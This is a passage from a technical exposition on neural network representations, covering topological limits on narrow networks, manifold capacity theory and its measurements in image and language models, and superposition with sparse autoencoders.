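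At every layer, the rings therefore either stay linked or collide, and in both cases the network cannot classify them perfectly. The proof works for any monotonic activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid. It also works in d dimensions with d neurons per layer, for linked manifolds whose dimensions add up to d − 1. Olah had already proved a two-dimensional version, with a disc inside a wider ring and two neurons per layer, but that proof requires invertible activations such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU.

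### Folding and one extra neuron

The proof breaks down if an activation function can reverse the order of two numbers. The absolute value does this, and it amounts to folding the space along a plane. Replace y by |y| in the two rings. The lower half of X lands on the upper half, which leaves the half circle (cos t, |sin t|, 0), while Y stays where it is because its y is never negative. The linking number is now zero, since X runs along an arc and back again. The arc still passes through the centre of Y, so no plane separates them yet. Next replace y by 1 − y and take the absolute value of all three coordinates, which gives

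X = (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and Y = (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

For any angle, |sin| + |cos| is at least 1, so y + z − x is at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y. The plane y + z − x = 1/2 therefore separates them.

Many common network designs can fold their input space. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Since |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), a ReLU layer with a skip connection can compute the absolute value exactly. GELU, a popular activation function, falls slightly below zero for negative inputs before rising. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, can approximate a V shape near zero with suitable weights.

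One extra neuron per layer is also enough. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), folding one coordinate takes two neurons, and carrying the other two coordinates along takes one each. A plain ReLU network with four neurons per layer can therefore make the folds above one at a time. Ren and Lim use a theorem by Hanin and Sellke to show that width d + 1 is enough to separate any classes in d dimensions that don't touch.

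### Experiments with linked shapes

Ren and Lim trained networks with three neurons per layer on 6,000 points from two thickened rings, using 30 random starts for each design and depth. The table gives the average and best percentage accuracy on held-out points.

| Network | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.3 (best 92.8) | 77.1 (best 92.5) | 63.1 (best 92.6) |
| GELU | 89.3 (best 92.9) | 90.0 (best 100) | 91.1 (best 100) |
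| ReLU with skip connections | 97.5 (best 100) | 98.5 (best 100) | 97.5 (best 100) |

The plain ReLU networks never got above 92.8 per cent at any depth up to 20. The theorem rules out a perfect score but doesn't limit how close a network can get. A narrow network can do quite well while misclassifying points in the region where the rings interlock. The theorem also doesn't explain why the ReLU average falls with depth. Very deep, narrow networks are hard to train, and the GELU average also fell to 52.8 per cent at depth 20.

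Ren and Lim also tracked the smallest distance between the rings from layer to layer. In the best ReLU network, it fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, where the rings collided. In the best network with skip connections, it reached 3.73 by the last layer. Both results fit the proof.

The results were less clear-cut for linked spheres in five dimensions, with five neurons per layer. With one linked pair, the best network with skip connections scored 100 per cent and the best plain ReLU network 98.6. With 50 pairs they scored 80.9 and 80.2, while GELU scored 84.8. Skip connections make folding possible, but in this test they hardly helped when there were many linked pairs. Either training didn't find the folds or five layers were too few to make them all.

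Ren and Lim then looked for links in CIFAR-10. They reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to three, its coordinates along the directions in which the images vary most. They then joined neighbouring images of each class into loops and calculated the linking numbers of loops from different classes. They repeated this eleven times with freshly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70 per cent of the runs, 8 in fewer than 30 per cent, and 10 fell in between. Deer and dogs were linked in 91 per cent of the runs, and frogs and ships in 18 per cent.

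Networks also confused the linked pairs more often. Confusion had a rank correlation of about 0.48 with linking, compared with 0.41 with the average distance between the images of the two classes. In networks without skip connections, the best activation that can fold scored 90.8 per cent on deer and dogs, and the best one that can't scored 89.6 per cent. For frogs and ships the gap was 0.1 points, and with skip connections the advantage for deer and dogs disappeared, as the theory predicts. On bird and deer images, GELU's advantage over ReLU grew to 6.5 points near a detected link, but only 31 test images were that close, so the gap amounts to about two images.

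All of these results describe a three-dimensional projection of the data. DiCarlo and Cox warned that the manifolds of their two faces seem to cross in a three-dimensional picture although they don't cross in the full space, and a projection can similarly create links. When Ren and Lim used random three-dimensional projections, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes, and even frogs and ships were linked in 11 of 20 projections. Similar-looking classes are also likely to be both hard to tell apart and close enough to interlock in a projection. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational, which seems right.

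### Layers that simplify the shape of a class

Naitzat and colleagues instead measured the shape of each class by itself. They used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A ring has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1) and a solid blob (1, 0, 0). They estimated these numbers at every layer of networks trained to near-perfect accuracy. One data set had nine pairs of interlocked solid rings. The networks usually had 15 or more neurons per layer, so the barrier for width 3 didn't apply.

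In nearly every case the Betti numbers fell until each class was a single blob. They fell faster with ReLU than with tanh, and the loops of the interlocked rings took longest to disappear. Shallower networks made most of the change in their last few layers. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, found a similar pattern in a small network trained on a twisted torus. The early layers roughly preserved the torus's topology and the deeper ones changed it, although noise made the measurements in the later layers unreliable.

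The tanh result needs explaining, because a tanh layer with an invertible matrix can't change Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the change to rounding, since a computer stores tanh of a large number as exactly 1. A simpler reason may be that a layer can squash a ring until its hole is narrower than the distance between neighbouring sample points. The hole still exists, but a method that works from a finite sample no longer detects it.

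For real images, how much the layers simplify the topology depends heavily on the scale at which it is measured. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks with ten neurons per layer to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. At a fine scale, the Betti numbers of the zeros added up to 525 in the input. With ReLU, the total fell to 199 after one layer, 27 after three and 1 after six. With tanh, it was still 9 after ten layers. At the coarsest of their three scales, the total was already 1 in the input, the minimum possible.

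Classification doesn't require this simplification. If a fourth coordinate is 0 on one ring and 1 on the other, a hyperplane separates them even though both are still rings. Naitzat and colleagues trained their networks until the outputs were concentrated near 0 and 1, which gathers each class into a small region. This may explain much of the simplification in the last layers.

### Does topology matter in wide networks?

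There is a strong argument that image classes aren't linked in pixel space. Two manifolds can always be pulled apart without touching if their dimensions add up to less than d − 1, where d is the dimension of the space around them. Olah cites a related result, that any n-dimensional manifold can be untangled in 2n + 2 dimensions. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of n for ImageNet is 43, so 88 dimensions would be enough, and the images have 150,528. Even if the true n were ten times as high, 862 dimensions would be enough. On these figures, the image classes of CIFAR-10 can't be linked in pixel space, however often they are linked in three dimensions.

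Ren and Lim answer that wide models contain narrow places, such as compressed layers and the small projections inside each attention head. The dimension count partly supports them. Two classes of dimension 43 have plenty of room in a layer of 1,000 neurons, but they could be linked in a bottleneck of 64. Folding may therefore matter there if the class manifolds still have such a high dimension when they reach the bottleneck. Nobody has shown that this happens in a trained image classifier.

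Olah was unsure how much a link between classes would matter even if it existed. A network can stretch the linked part of a class very thin and misclassify only a few inputs. Its representation would then change very abruptly near the link, which Olah connected with the tiny modifications to images that make good classifiers fail.

In most wide layers, topology probably doesn't prevent the classes from being separated, and whether they are separated probably depends on geometry, meaning the size, curvature and number of the class manifolds. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews work that uses a quantity called manifold capacity to relate the separability of classes to the dimension and radius of their manifolds.

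## Measuring how separable class manifolds are

A linear classifier trained on a layer's activation vectors shows whether a hyperplane can separate the classes there, but not how close they are to becoming inseparable. Manifold capacity measures this. It is roughly the largest number of class manifolds per dimension that a hyperplane can split into two groups when the classes are assigned to groups at random. The idea grew out of Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem about single points.

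### Splitting single points

P points in N dimensions can be labelled plus or minus in 2^P ways. Cover counted the labellings for which a hyperplane through the origin separates the plus points from the minus points. His count holds for any arrangement of the points in which no N of them lie in one hyperplane through the origin.

Call this number C(P, N), and add one more point. Every labelling that worked before still works with the new point on at least one side. It works with the new point on either side if some hyperplane that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on whichever side one likes. A hyperplane that has to contain the new point has one dimension fewer to move in, so there are C(P, N − 1) such labellings. That gives

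C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

Starting from a single point, which can have two labels, the rule adds up to

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

For three points in general position in the plane, a line through the origin can separate the two classes in 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. For four points, it can do so in 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16.

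Dividing C(P, N) by 2^P gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce, which equals the chance of at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N, the share is exactly one half. In high dimensions it drops steeply around P = 2N. With N = 1,000, a hyperplane can produce about 99 per cent of the labellings of 1,900 points, but fewer than 2 per cent of those of 2,100 points.

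Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, contrasts this capacity of 2N points with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be separated under every labelling. For hyperplanes through the origin the VC dimension is N, so tolerating rare failures nearly doubles the number of points.

### From points to whole classes

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaces the points to be classified with manifolds. All points on a manifold share one of two labels, so P manifolds have 2^P possible labellings even though they contain infinitely many points. The manifold capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane in N dimensions can still separate randomly labelled manifolds with high probability.

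If a manifold lies entirely on one side of a hyperplane, so does every weighted average of its points. The set of all these averages is the manifold's convex hull, so only the hull matters for linear separability. For example, a flat ring is exactly as hard to separate as the disc it encloses.

If the manifolds shrink to points, α is 2. At the other extreme, each manifold grows until it fills an endless flat space of D dimensions. A hyperplane can keep such a flat on one side only by running parallel to it, so the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane must also be perpendicular to all D directions of the flat. P manifolds impose PD of these conditions. That leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate P points, one for each flat. By Cover's result this works up to P = 2(N − PD), and therefore

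P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 2,000 random points but only about 20 unbounded 50-dimensional affine subspaces. For finite-size manifolds that span 50 dimensions, the number is between these two.

### Radius and dimension

Balls are the easiest case. Take a D-dimensional ball of radius R whose centre is at distance 1 from the origin. Let w be the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, scaled so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The component of w along the ball's D directions then has length about √D. Measured by the inner product with w, the point of the ball nearest the wrong side is therefore about R√D closer to it than the centre is.

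Separating the balls is thus like separating their centres with a margin of R√D to spare. The ball's outer points are also farther from the origin than its centre, and correcting for this leaves an effective margin of

κ = R√D / √(1 + R²).

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner had already found the capacity α₀ for random points that must keep a margin κ:

1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, taken over all t below κ,

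where φ is the standard bell curve. With no margin the integral is 1/2, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. With a large margin it is close to κ², so the capacity is close to 1/κ². Putting in the effective margin gives

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

Using an effective margin requires a high dimension, though Chung and colleagues found that about 5 is enough in practice. The short formula also requires R√D to be well above 1. The table covers a layer with N = 1,000 and D = 50, for which the short formula gives 1,000 × (1 + 1/R²)/50 classes.

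| Radius R | Classes by the short formula | Classes by Gardner's integral |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 |
| 1 | 40 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 2,020 | about 740 |

Starting from radius 2 and dimension 50, halving the radius raises the number of separable classes from about 25 to about 40, while halving the dimension raises it to about 50. Shrinking a very large manifold hardly helps until its radius falls to about 2. In the last row, R√D is only 0.7 and the short formula fails, because it gives more separable classes than would be possible if each class were a single point.

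Chung and colleagues defined a radius and dimension that apply to manifolds of any shape, because real class manifolds aren't balls. The hyperplane that separates a set of labelled manifolds with the widest margin has a normal vector that is a weighted sum of anchor points, at most one from the convex hull of each manifold. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds rotate or their labels change.

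The manifold radius is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension is computed from random vectors with independent, normally distributed coordinates in the manifold's own D-dimensional space. Each vector has a corresponding anchor point, and the dimension is the average squared length of the vector's projection onto the direction from the centre to that point. It equals D for a ball and is at most D for other shapes.

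The difference can be large. Chung and colleagues considered an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small, its manifold dimension is about 14, because the short axes hardly affect where the anchor points lie. As the whole ellipsoid grows, the dimension rises towards 200.

Manifold dimension also differs from intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for any closed curve, including the one formed by the cup photographs. If such a curve twists through D dimensions, its manifold dimension is only about 2 log D when the curve is small and approaches D when it is large. A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension would be the same in both cases, but separating the large curve from others requires a space with far more dimensions.

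Capacity also depends on how the manifolds lie relative to one another. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, define centre correlation as the average absolute cosine of the angle, measured at the origin, between the centres of pairs of manifolds. If the centres point in similar directions, it is harder to separate an arbitrary half of the manifolds from the rest with a hyperplane, so capacity falls.

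### Capacity across the layers of image networks

Researchers measure capacity by removing dimensions, because a trained network has a fixed number of classes and they can't keep adding more until separation fails. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes projecting the classes onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which they are still separable at least half the time. Dividing the number of classes by that critical dimension gives the capacity. This is slow for large data sets, so most studies calculate capacity from the anchor points, which is much faster.

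Chung's thesis reported that capacity rises through GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Cohen and colleagues then made the first detailed study, on networks that were a few years old by 2020. They took 50 ImageNet classes at a time and recorded 4,096 randomly chosen neurons in each layer. In AlexNet, for the 10% of each class's images that the network scored highest, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.

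With these numbers, the short formula gives a capacity of about 0.02 at the start and 0.13 at the end. A random projection could therefore reduce the final representation to about 390 dimensions before the 50 classes became inseparable, compared with about 2,600 for the raw pixels. By the same formula, the fall in dimension alone would multiply capacity by 4 and the fall in radius alone by 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also found that the fall in dimension mattered more, by comparing the real manifolds with balls that had each layer's dimension but the pixel layer's radius. These balls had 90 per cent of the full capacity in the early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones.

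Two controls make it likely that training caused the improvement. AlexNet with random weights barely improved from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, the trained network's capacity stayed at its starting level at every layer. Centre correlation also fell with depth in the trained network but, for these classes, not in the untrained one. Surprisingly, though, the dimension and radius of the pandas in pixel space are close to those the theory gives for a cloud of 100 random points, about 73 and 1.46. By this measure, the pandas are hardly more of a group in pixel space than pictures drawn at random.

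Individual operations often improved some measures of the geometry while worsening others. ReLU usually reduced the radius and the centre correlation but increased the dimension, while max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) reduced radius and dimension but usually increased correlation. Only the full sequences of operations consistently improved the geometry.

Cohen and colleagues also changed the manifolds directly. Enlarging them around their centres lowered capacity, and randomising the centres' positions raised it, mostly in the early layers. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation between layers, because they changed nothing else about the manifolds.

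### Where memorised labels appear

A network can fit randomly assigned labels. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used capacity to find out which layers do this. They trained image networks on data with some of the labels randomly shuffled (half of all labels in the main runs), and then grouped the mislabelled images in two ways, by the wrong label used in training and by the correct label. Their main results come from VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-100, with 50 images from each of the 100 classes.

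At the peak of test accuracy during training, capacity for the correct labels rose with depth, even for images the network had seen only with wrong labels. Capacity for the wrong labels stayed near 0.04, the value for random points. By the end of training, the network had memorised the wrong labels. In the last layers, capacity for these labels rose abruptly and capacity for the correct labels fell. The early layers had hardly changed.

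If memorisation occurs mostly in the late layers, as the measurements suggest, returning those layers to an earlier state should reverse it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer's weights at a time to their values from earlier in training. As predicted, resetting only the last convolutional layer raised test accuracy to more than 90 per cent of the network's peak, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights.

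Stephenson and colleagues explain the pattern by how learning starts. Correctly labelled images of one class share features, so their effects on the weights add up. Randomly labelled images share few features, so their effects nearly cancel. The early layers therefore learn mostly from the correct labels. This argument applies only near the start of training, and they did not explain why the change with depth is so abrupt.

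### Capacity as a measure of feature learning

Some networks learn a task while their inner layers hardly change. The last layer learns a good combination of the more or less random features already there. Researchers call this lazy learning, and they call training that builds new features rich learning. Test accuracy improves in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained networks with a setting that controls how fast the middle layers learn relative to the last one. Capacity in the last hidden layer rose with that setting, both in two-layer networks on artificial data and in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also proved a version of this for a two-layer network, but only after one training step with the output weights held fixed. In the limit of large networks, a larger step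 always gives a higher capacity, and test accuracy increases with capacity.

Manifold radius and dimension give detail that capacity alone does not. In the two-layer networks, both fell at first as training became richer, but in still richer training the dimension kept falling while the radius grew again. Recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks ended with about the same capacity whether their initial connections were simple or complex, but some reached it with a larger radius and a smaller dimension, and others with the reverse.

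Training that gives a layer high capacity for the training classes can make other classes harder to separate. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. As training became richer, accuracy on the new classes improved, then dropped sharply at the richest settings, with no similar drop on CIFAR-10. The capacity of the CIFAR-100 manifolds also fell, because their radius grew in VGG-11 and their dimension grew in ResNet-18. A layer's capacity is therefore specific to a set of classes, and high capacity for one set is weak evidence of high capacity for another.

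In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only much later. They tracked the critical dimension while networks learned tasks such as addition modulo 113. The representation improved gradually throughout, although test accuracy jumped late. They attribute the delay to the last layer, which fits the training examples before the representation is good enough to generalise.

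### Testing with random labels

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* presents random two-way tasks as a simple way to judge how well separated a set of object manifolds is. Real tasks don't come with random labels, but random labels favour no particular grouping of the objects, which makes sense for a layer that has to serve many purposes.

Random labels can be a misleading test of a layer that has only one purpose. For example, if 1,000 classes lie at separate points on a circle in the plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so a linear classifier can identify every class. Yet almost no random labelling of the points is linearly separable, so the arrangement scores very poorly on the capacity measure.

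Image classification is closer to separating one class from all the others than to splitting the classes in half. Chung and colleagues calculated the capacity when only a fraction f of the manifolds has a plus label. For points, capacity grows roughly as 1/(f |log f|) when f is small. The gain also holds for manifolds as long as f times the squared radius is well below 1. Separating one class from 999 others gives f = 0.001, and with a radius of 1.4 the product is about 0.002. Classifying ImageNet images is therefore much easier than the random task that defines capacity.

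If classes cluster, with all animals on one side of the space and all vehicles on the other, the centres within each group are correlated. This makes random splits of the classes harder to separate but is ideal for telling animals from vehicles. Lower centre correlation therefore improves a general-purpose layer but may not help with a specific task.

Newer work can replace the random labels with fixed ones. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an open-weight language model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, logical expressions of up to 31 operations to evaluate, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The model worked through them in writing, one operation at a time. For each operation, Chun and colleagues divided 256 expressions into two sets by whether the operation came out true or false. The capacity is 2/N*,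 where N* is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two sets.

Capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote down the result, then fell back. It rose again, less strongly, when the model used that result in a later operation. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same vectors stayed highly accurate long after the first peak. The two results are compatible because the classifier needs only one direction among thousands that separates the two sets, while high capacity requires the sets to stay separable in a small random projection. Chun and colleagues interpret the fall as the model freeing up room for the next step. That is plausible, but capacity shows only when a result is easy to read out, and the later layers may not read it out at that moment.

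### Sampled points in place of a surface

The theory describes whole manifolds, but the data are always a finite number of images. The convex hull of a sample lies inside the convex hull of its manifold, so a hyperplane that separates the manifolds also separates the samples, but one that separates the samples may cut through the manifolds. Measured capacity is therefore an overestimate, and using fewer images makes the overestimate larger.

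A capacity figure means little without the number of images per class, because even classes of randomly assigned points have some capacity. If each class has M random points, Cover's result implies that a hyperplane can still split them until the total number of points reaches 2N, so the capacity is 2/M. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class, which gives 0.04, the capacity they found for the wrong labels before memorisation. In 1,000 dimensions that is 40 classes, as many as the short formula allows for balls of radius 1 and dimension 50.

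Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each capacity by 2/M. On that scale, AlexNet's capacity rose from the random level at the pixels to about ten times that level in the last layers. They also built manifolds by shifting or shearing a single picture in steps as small as they liked, and added samples until the capacity levelled off. For the largest shifts, capacity rose almost 100-fold through the network. This check isn't possible for a natural class such as "panda", because nobody can generate all its images.

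### Correlated classes

Chung and colleagues derived their formulas for manifolds that point in independent random directions, and they listed correlations as future work. Real classes are correlated. For example, the manifolds for cats and dogs have similar centres and vary in similar ways, since both animals can turn their heads or stand in the shade.

Cohen and colleagues proposed the first remedy, which was to find a few directions that the centres of all the classes share, remove those directions from the data, and apply the original theory to what was left. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, showed that this method clearly overestimated the capacity found by direct simulation in the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures.

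Their own formula includes the correlations from the start, both between centres and between the axes along which the classes vary. It matched the simulations of that network closely. For balls of radius r at distance r₀ from the origin, with a correlation ψ between centres and λ between axes, the capacity at a given dimension depends only on the ratio

r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ)).

Correlation between the centres acts like moving them towards the origin, and correlation between the axes acts like shrinking the balls. In the earlier example with N = 1,000 and D = 50, if the balls have radius 1 and their centres are at distance 1 from the origin, a correlation of 0.75 between the centres doubles the effective ratio of radius to distance from 1 to 2. The number of separable classes then falls from about 40 to about 25. An equal correlation between the axes would cancel this loss.

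Correlated axes help because one hyperplane can run parallel to the directions that all the classes share. If turning a cat and turning a dog move their representations along the same directions in a layer's space, the classifier has to ignore only one set of directions instead of one per class. When the axes are identical, balls of any radius are as easy to separate as points.

The same ratio also appears when reading out a continuous quantity, such as an angle, instead of a class. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends capacity to this case by requiring a linear readout to come within a set tolerance of the correct value. For a model with ball-shaped manifolds, the radius and the correlations again affect capacity only through a single equivalent radius, and capacity falls as this radius grows.

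## Features as sparse directions

The manifold for a class such as "cat" combines everything that can vary within the class, including pose, coat colour and lighting, and its capacity gives no information about how the layer encodes any one of these properties. To study properties one at a time, researchers usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides into two claims.

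Decomposability is the claim that a representation breaks down into features whose meanings don't depend on one another's values. If "handle" is such a feature, it means the same thing in a dim photograph as in a bright one. Linearity is the claim that each feature has its own direction and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

A layer could satisfy decomposability without linearity. For example, it might encode the cup's angle as a position on a ring and the lamp's brightness along a separate direction. Each property could be understood by itself, but no single direction would give the angle.

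Only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. The features themselves can be nonlinear functions of the input, and "dog snout" is a very complicated function of the pixels. Some of the best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that linear features are convenient for a network. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step.

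The hypothesis is hard to refute because nobody has a good definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admit that this is slightly circular. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. This causes interference, because an active feature also has a small projection onto the directions of other features.

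Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a model small enough to draw. The input x is a list of five feature strengths. A matrix W with two rows and five columns compresses it to a point in the plane, Wx, and the model then tries to recover all five numbers:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Each output is the projection of the point onto one feature's direction, plus a bias, with negative results replaced by zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting some features more than others.

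The result depends on sparsity, the share of the time a feature is zero. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The simplest case, two equally important features on a single line, shows why sparsity matters. The features have directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, with strength 0.7, the projections are 0.7 and −0.7, and ReLU turns these into 0.7 and 0, the correct values. If both are active with strength 0.7, they cancel and the model recovers neither.

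Suppose each of the two features is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that active strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Errors occur only when both are active, which has probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose average square is 1/6, so the total expected squared error is p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting the other's average gives an error equal to the other's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the line gives a smaller error when p is below 4/7. When both features are always active, the error is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 with one feature dropped. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.003 and 0.031, respectively.

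Without ReLU, the −0.7 would remain as an error, and storing more features than dimensions would never pay off. 

### Interference in a pentagon

Suppose five features are represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When features are active at strength 1, the projections before ReLU are as follows.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
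|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With only feature 1 active, the interference with each neighbour is cos 72° = 0.309, and with each of the two far corners it is cos 144° = −0.809. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.309 would also remove the neighbours' values, but it would reduce feature 1 to 0.691. Making every direction about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447 restores feature 1 to 1 and keeps the others at 0. But when feature 1 is active at half strength, its output is then only 0.28. The trained model has a milder version of this solution, with a slight negative bias and directions that are not of length one.

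The last row is a failure because the absent feature 2 gets more than three times the value of either present feature. Such failures are rare when features are sparse. If the five features are independent, two or more are active in about 8 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity, compared with 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all the features onto its direction. Each feature in the pentagon gets 1/2.5, or two fifths, of a dimension. When they trained a model with 400 possible features and only 30 dimensions, the fractions for the features it stored clustered at simple values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5. They suspect that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model.

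### What the synthetic data assume

The experiment shows that superposition can occur in a trained network. How far this result carries over to large networks depends on the synthetic data. Elhage and colleagues explicitly assume that the features are sparse, outnumber the neurons and differ in importance, and the way they generated the data adds two more assumptions.

Each feature is one-dimensional, a single number that is either zero or between 0 and 1. The features are also independent, because a separate random draw decides whether each one is active. That is where the p² came from. If the two features on the line were always active together, sharing the line would give a loss of p/3, which is higher than the loss from dropping one of them, whatever the sparsity. If they were never active together, sharing would add no loss. The best arrangement therefore depends on which features occur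 together, and Elhage and colleagues think that correlations are essential to understanding superposition in real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores its features in superposition, its neurons will respond to mixtures of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions from a large sample of activation vectors. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder calculates a list of strengths from an activation vector x:

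f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ),

where Wₑ is a matrix and b_d and bₑ are constant vectors. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The entries of f are the SAE's latents, a name that keeps them distinct from whatever features the network really uses. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to minimise

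‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over the sample.

The first term is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Alone, it would be useless for finding features, because an SAE with two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy every vector perfectly. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the strengths of the active latents, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from few of them. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

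The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate every feature and miss any weaker than λ/2, because when a single feature of strength a is present, the loss is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents instead of their total strength. TopK keeps only the K largest latents, while JumpReLU, used in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), sets each latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

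The low-dimension assumption is built into the decoder, where each latent is one number multiplying one direction. An SAE can therefore represent a ring only by covering it with several latents.

The independence assumption enters through the penalty, which is a sum with one term per latent, none of which depends on which other latents are active. The same loss follows from a statistical model in which each strength is drawn independently from its own exponential distribution and the reconstruction error is random noise. Minimising the loss over the strengths gives their most probable values under this model.

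The penalty does not make the resulting latents independent. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions always occur together, each at strength 1. The penalty is 2λ for two separate latents, but only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, for one latent along the diagonal between them. If the penalty counts active latents, these values are 2λ and λ. Merging the features therefore lowers the SAE's loss. TopK also favors merging, since one merged latent uses one of the K places instead of two.

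### The first large dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models without superposition, but their neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So training can favour neurons that respond to several features even without superposition.

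Bricken and colleagues then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of the original neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons, and some were specific to one kind of text, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Similar latents appeared in different models, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. They took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features, and found no satisfactory single measure of how well an SAE was working.

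### Tests against known features and random baselines

Other researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models and judged the SAEs by indirect measures, such as reconstruction error and how easily a language model could describe each latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores on such measures mean an SAE has found the right features.

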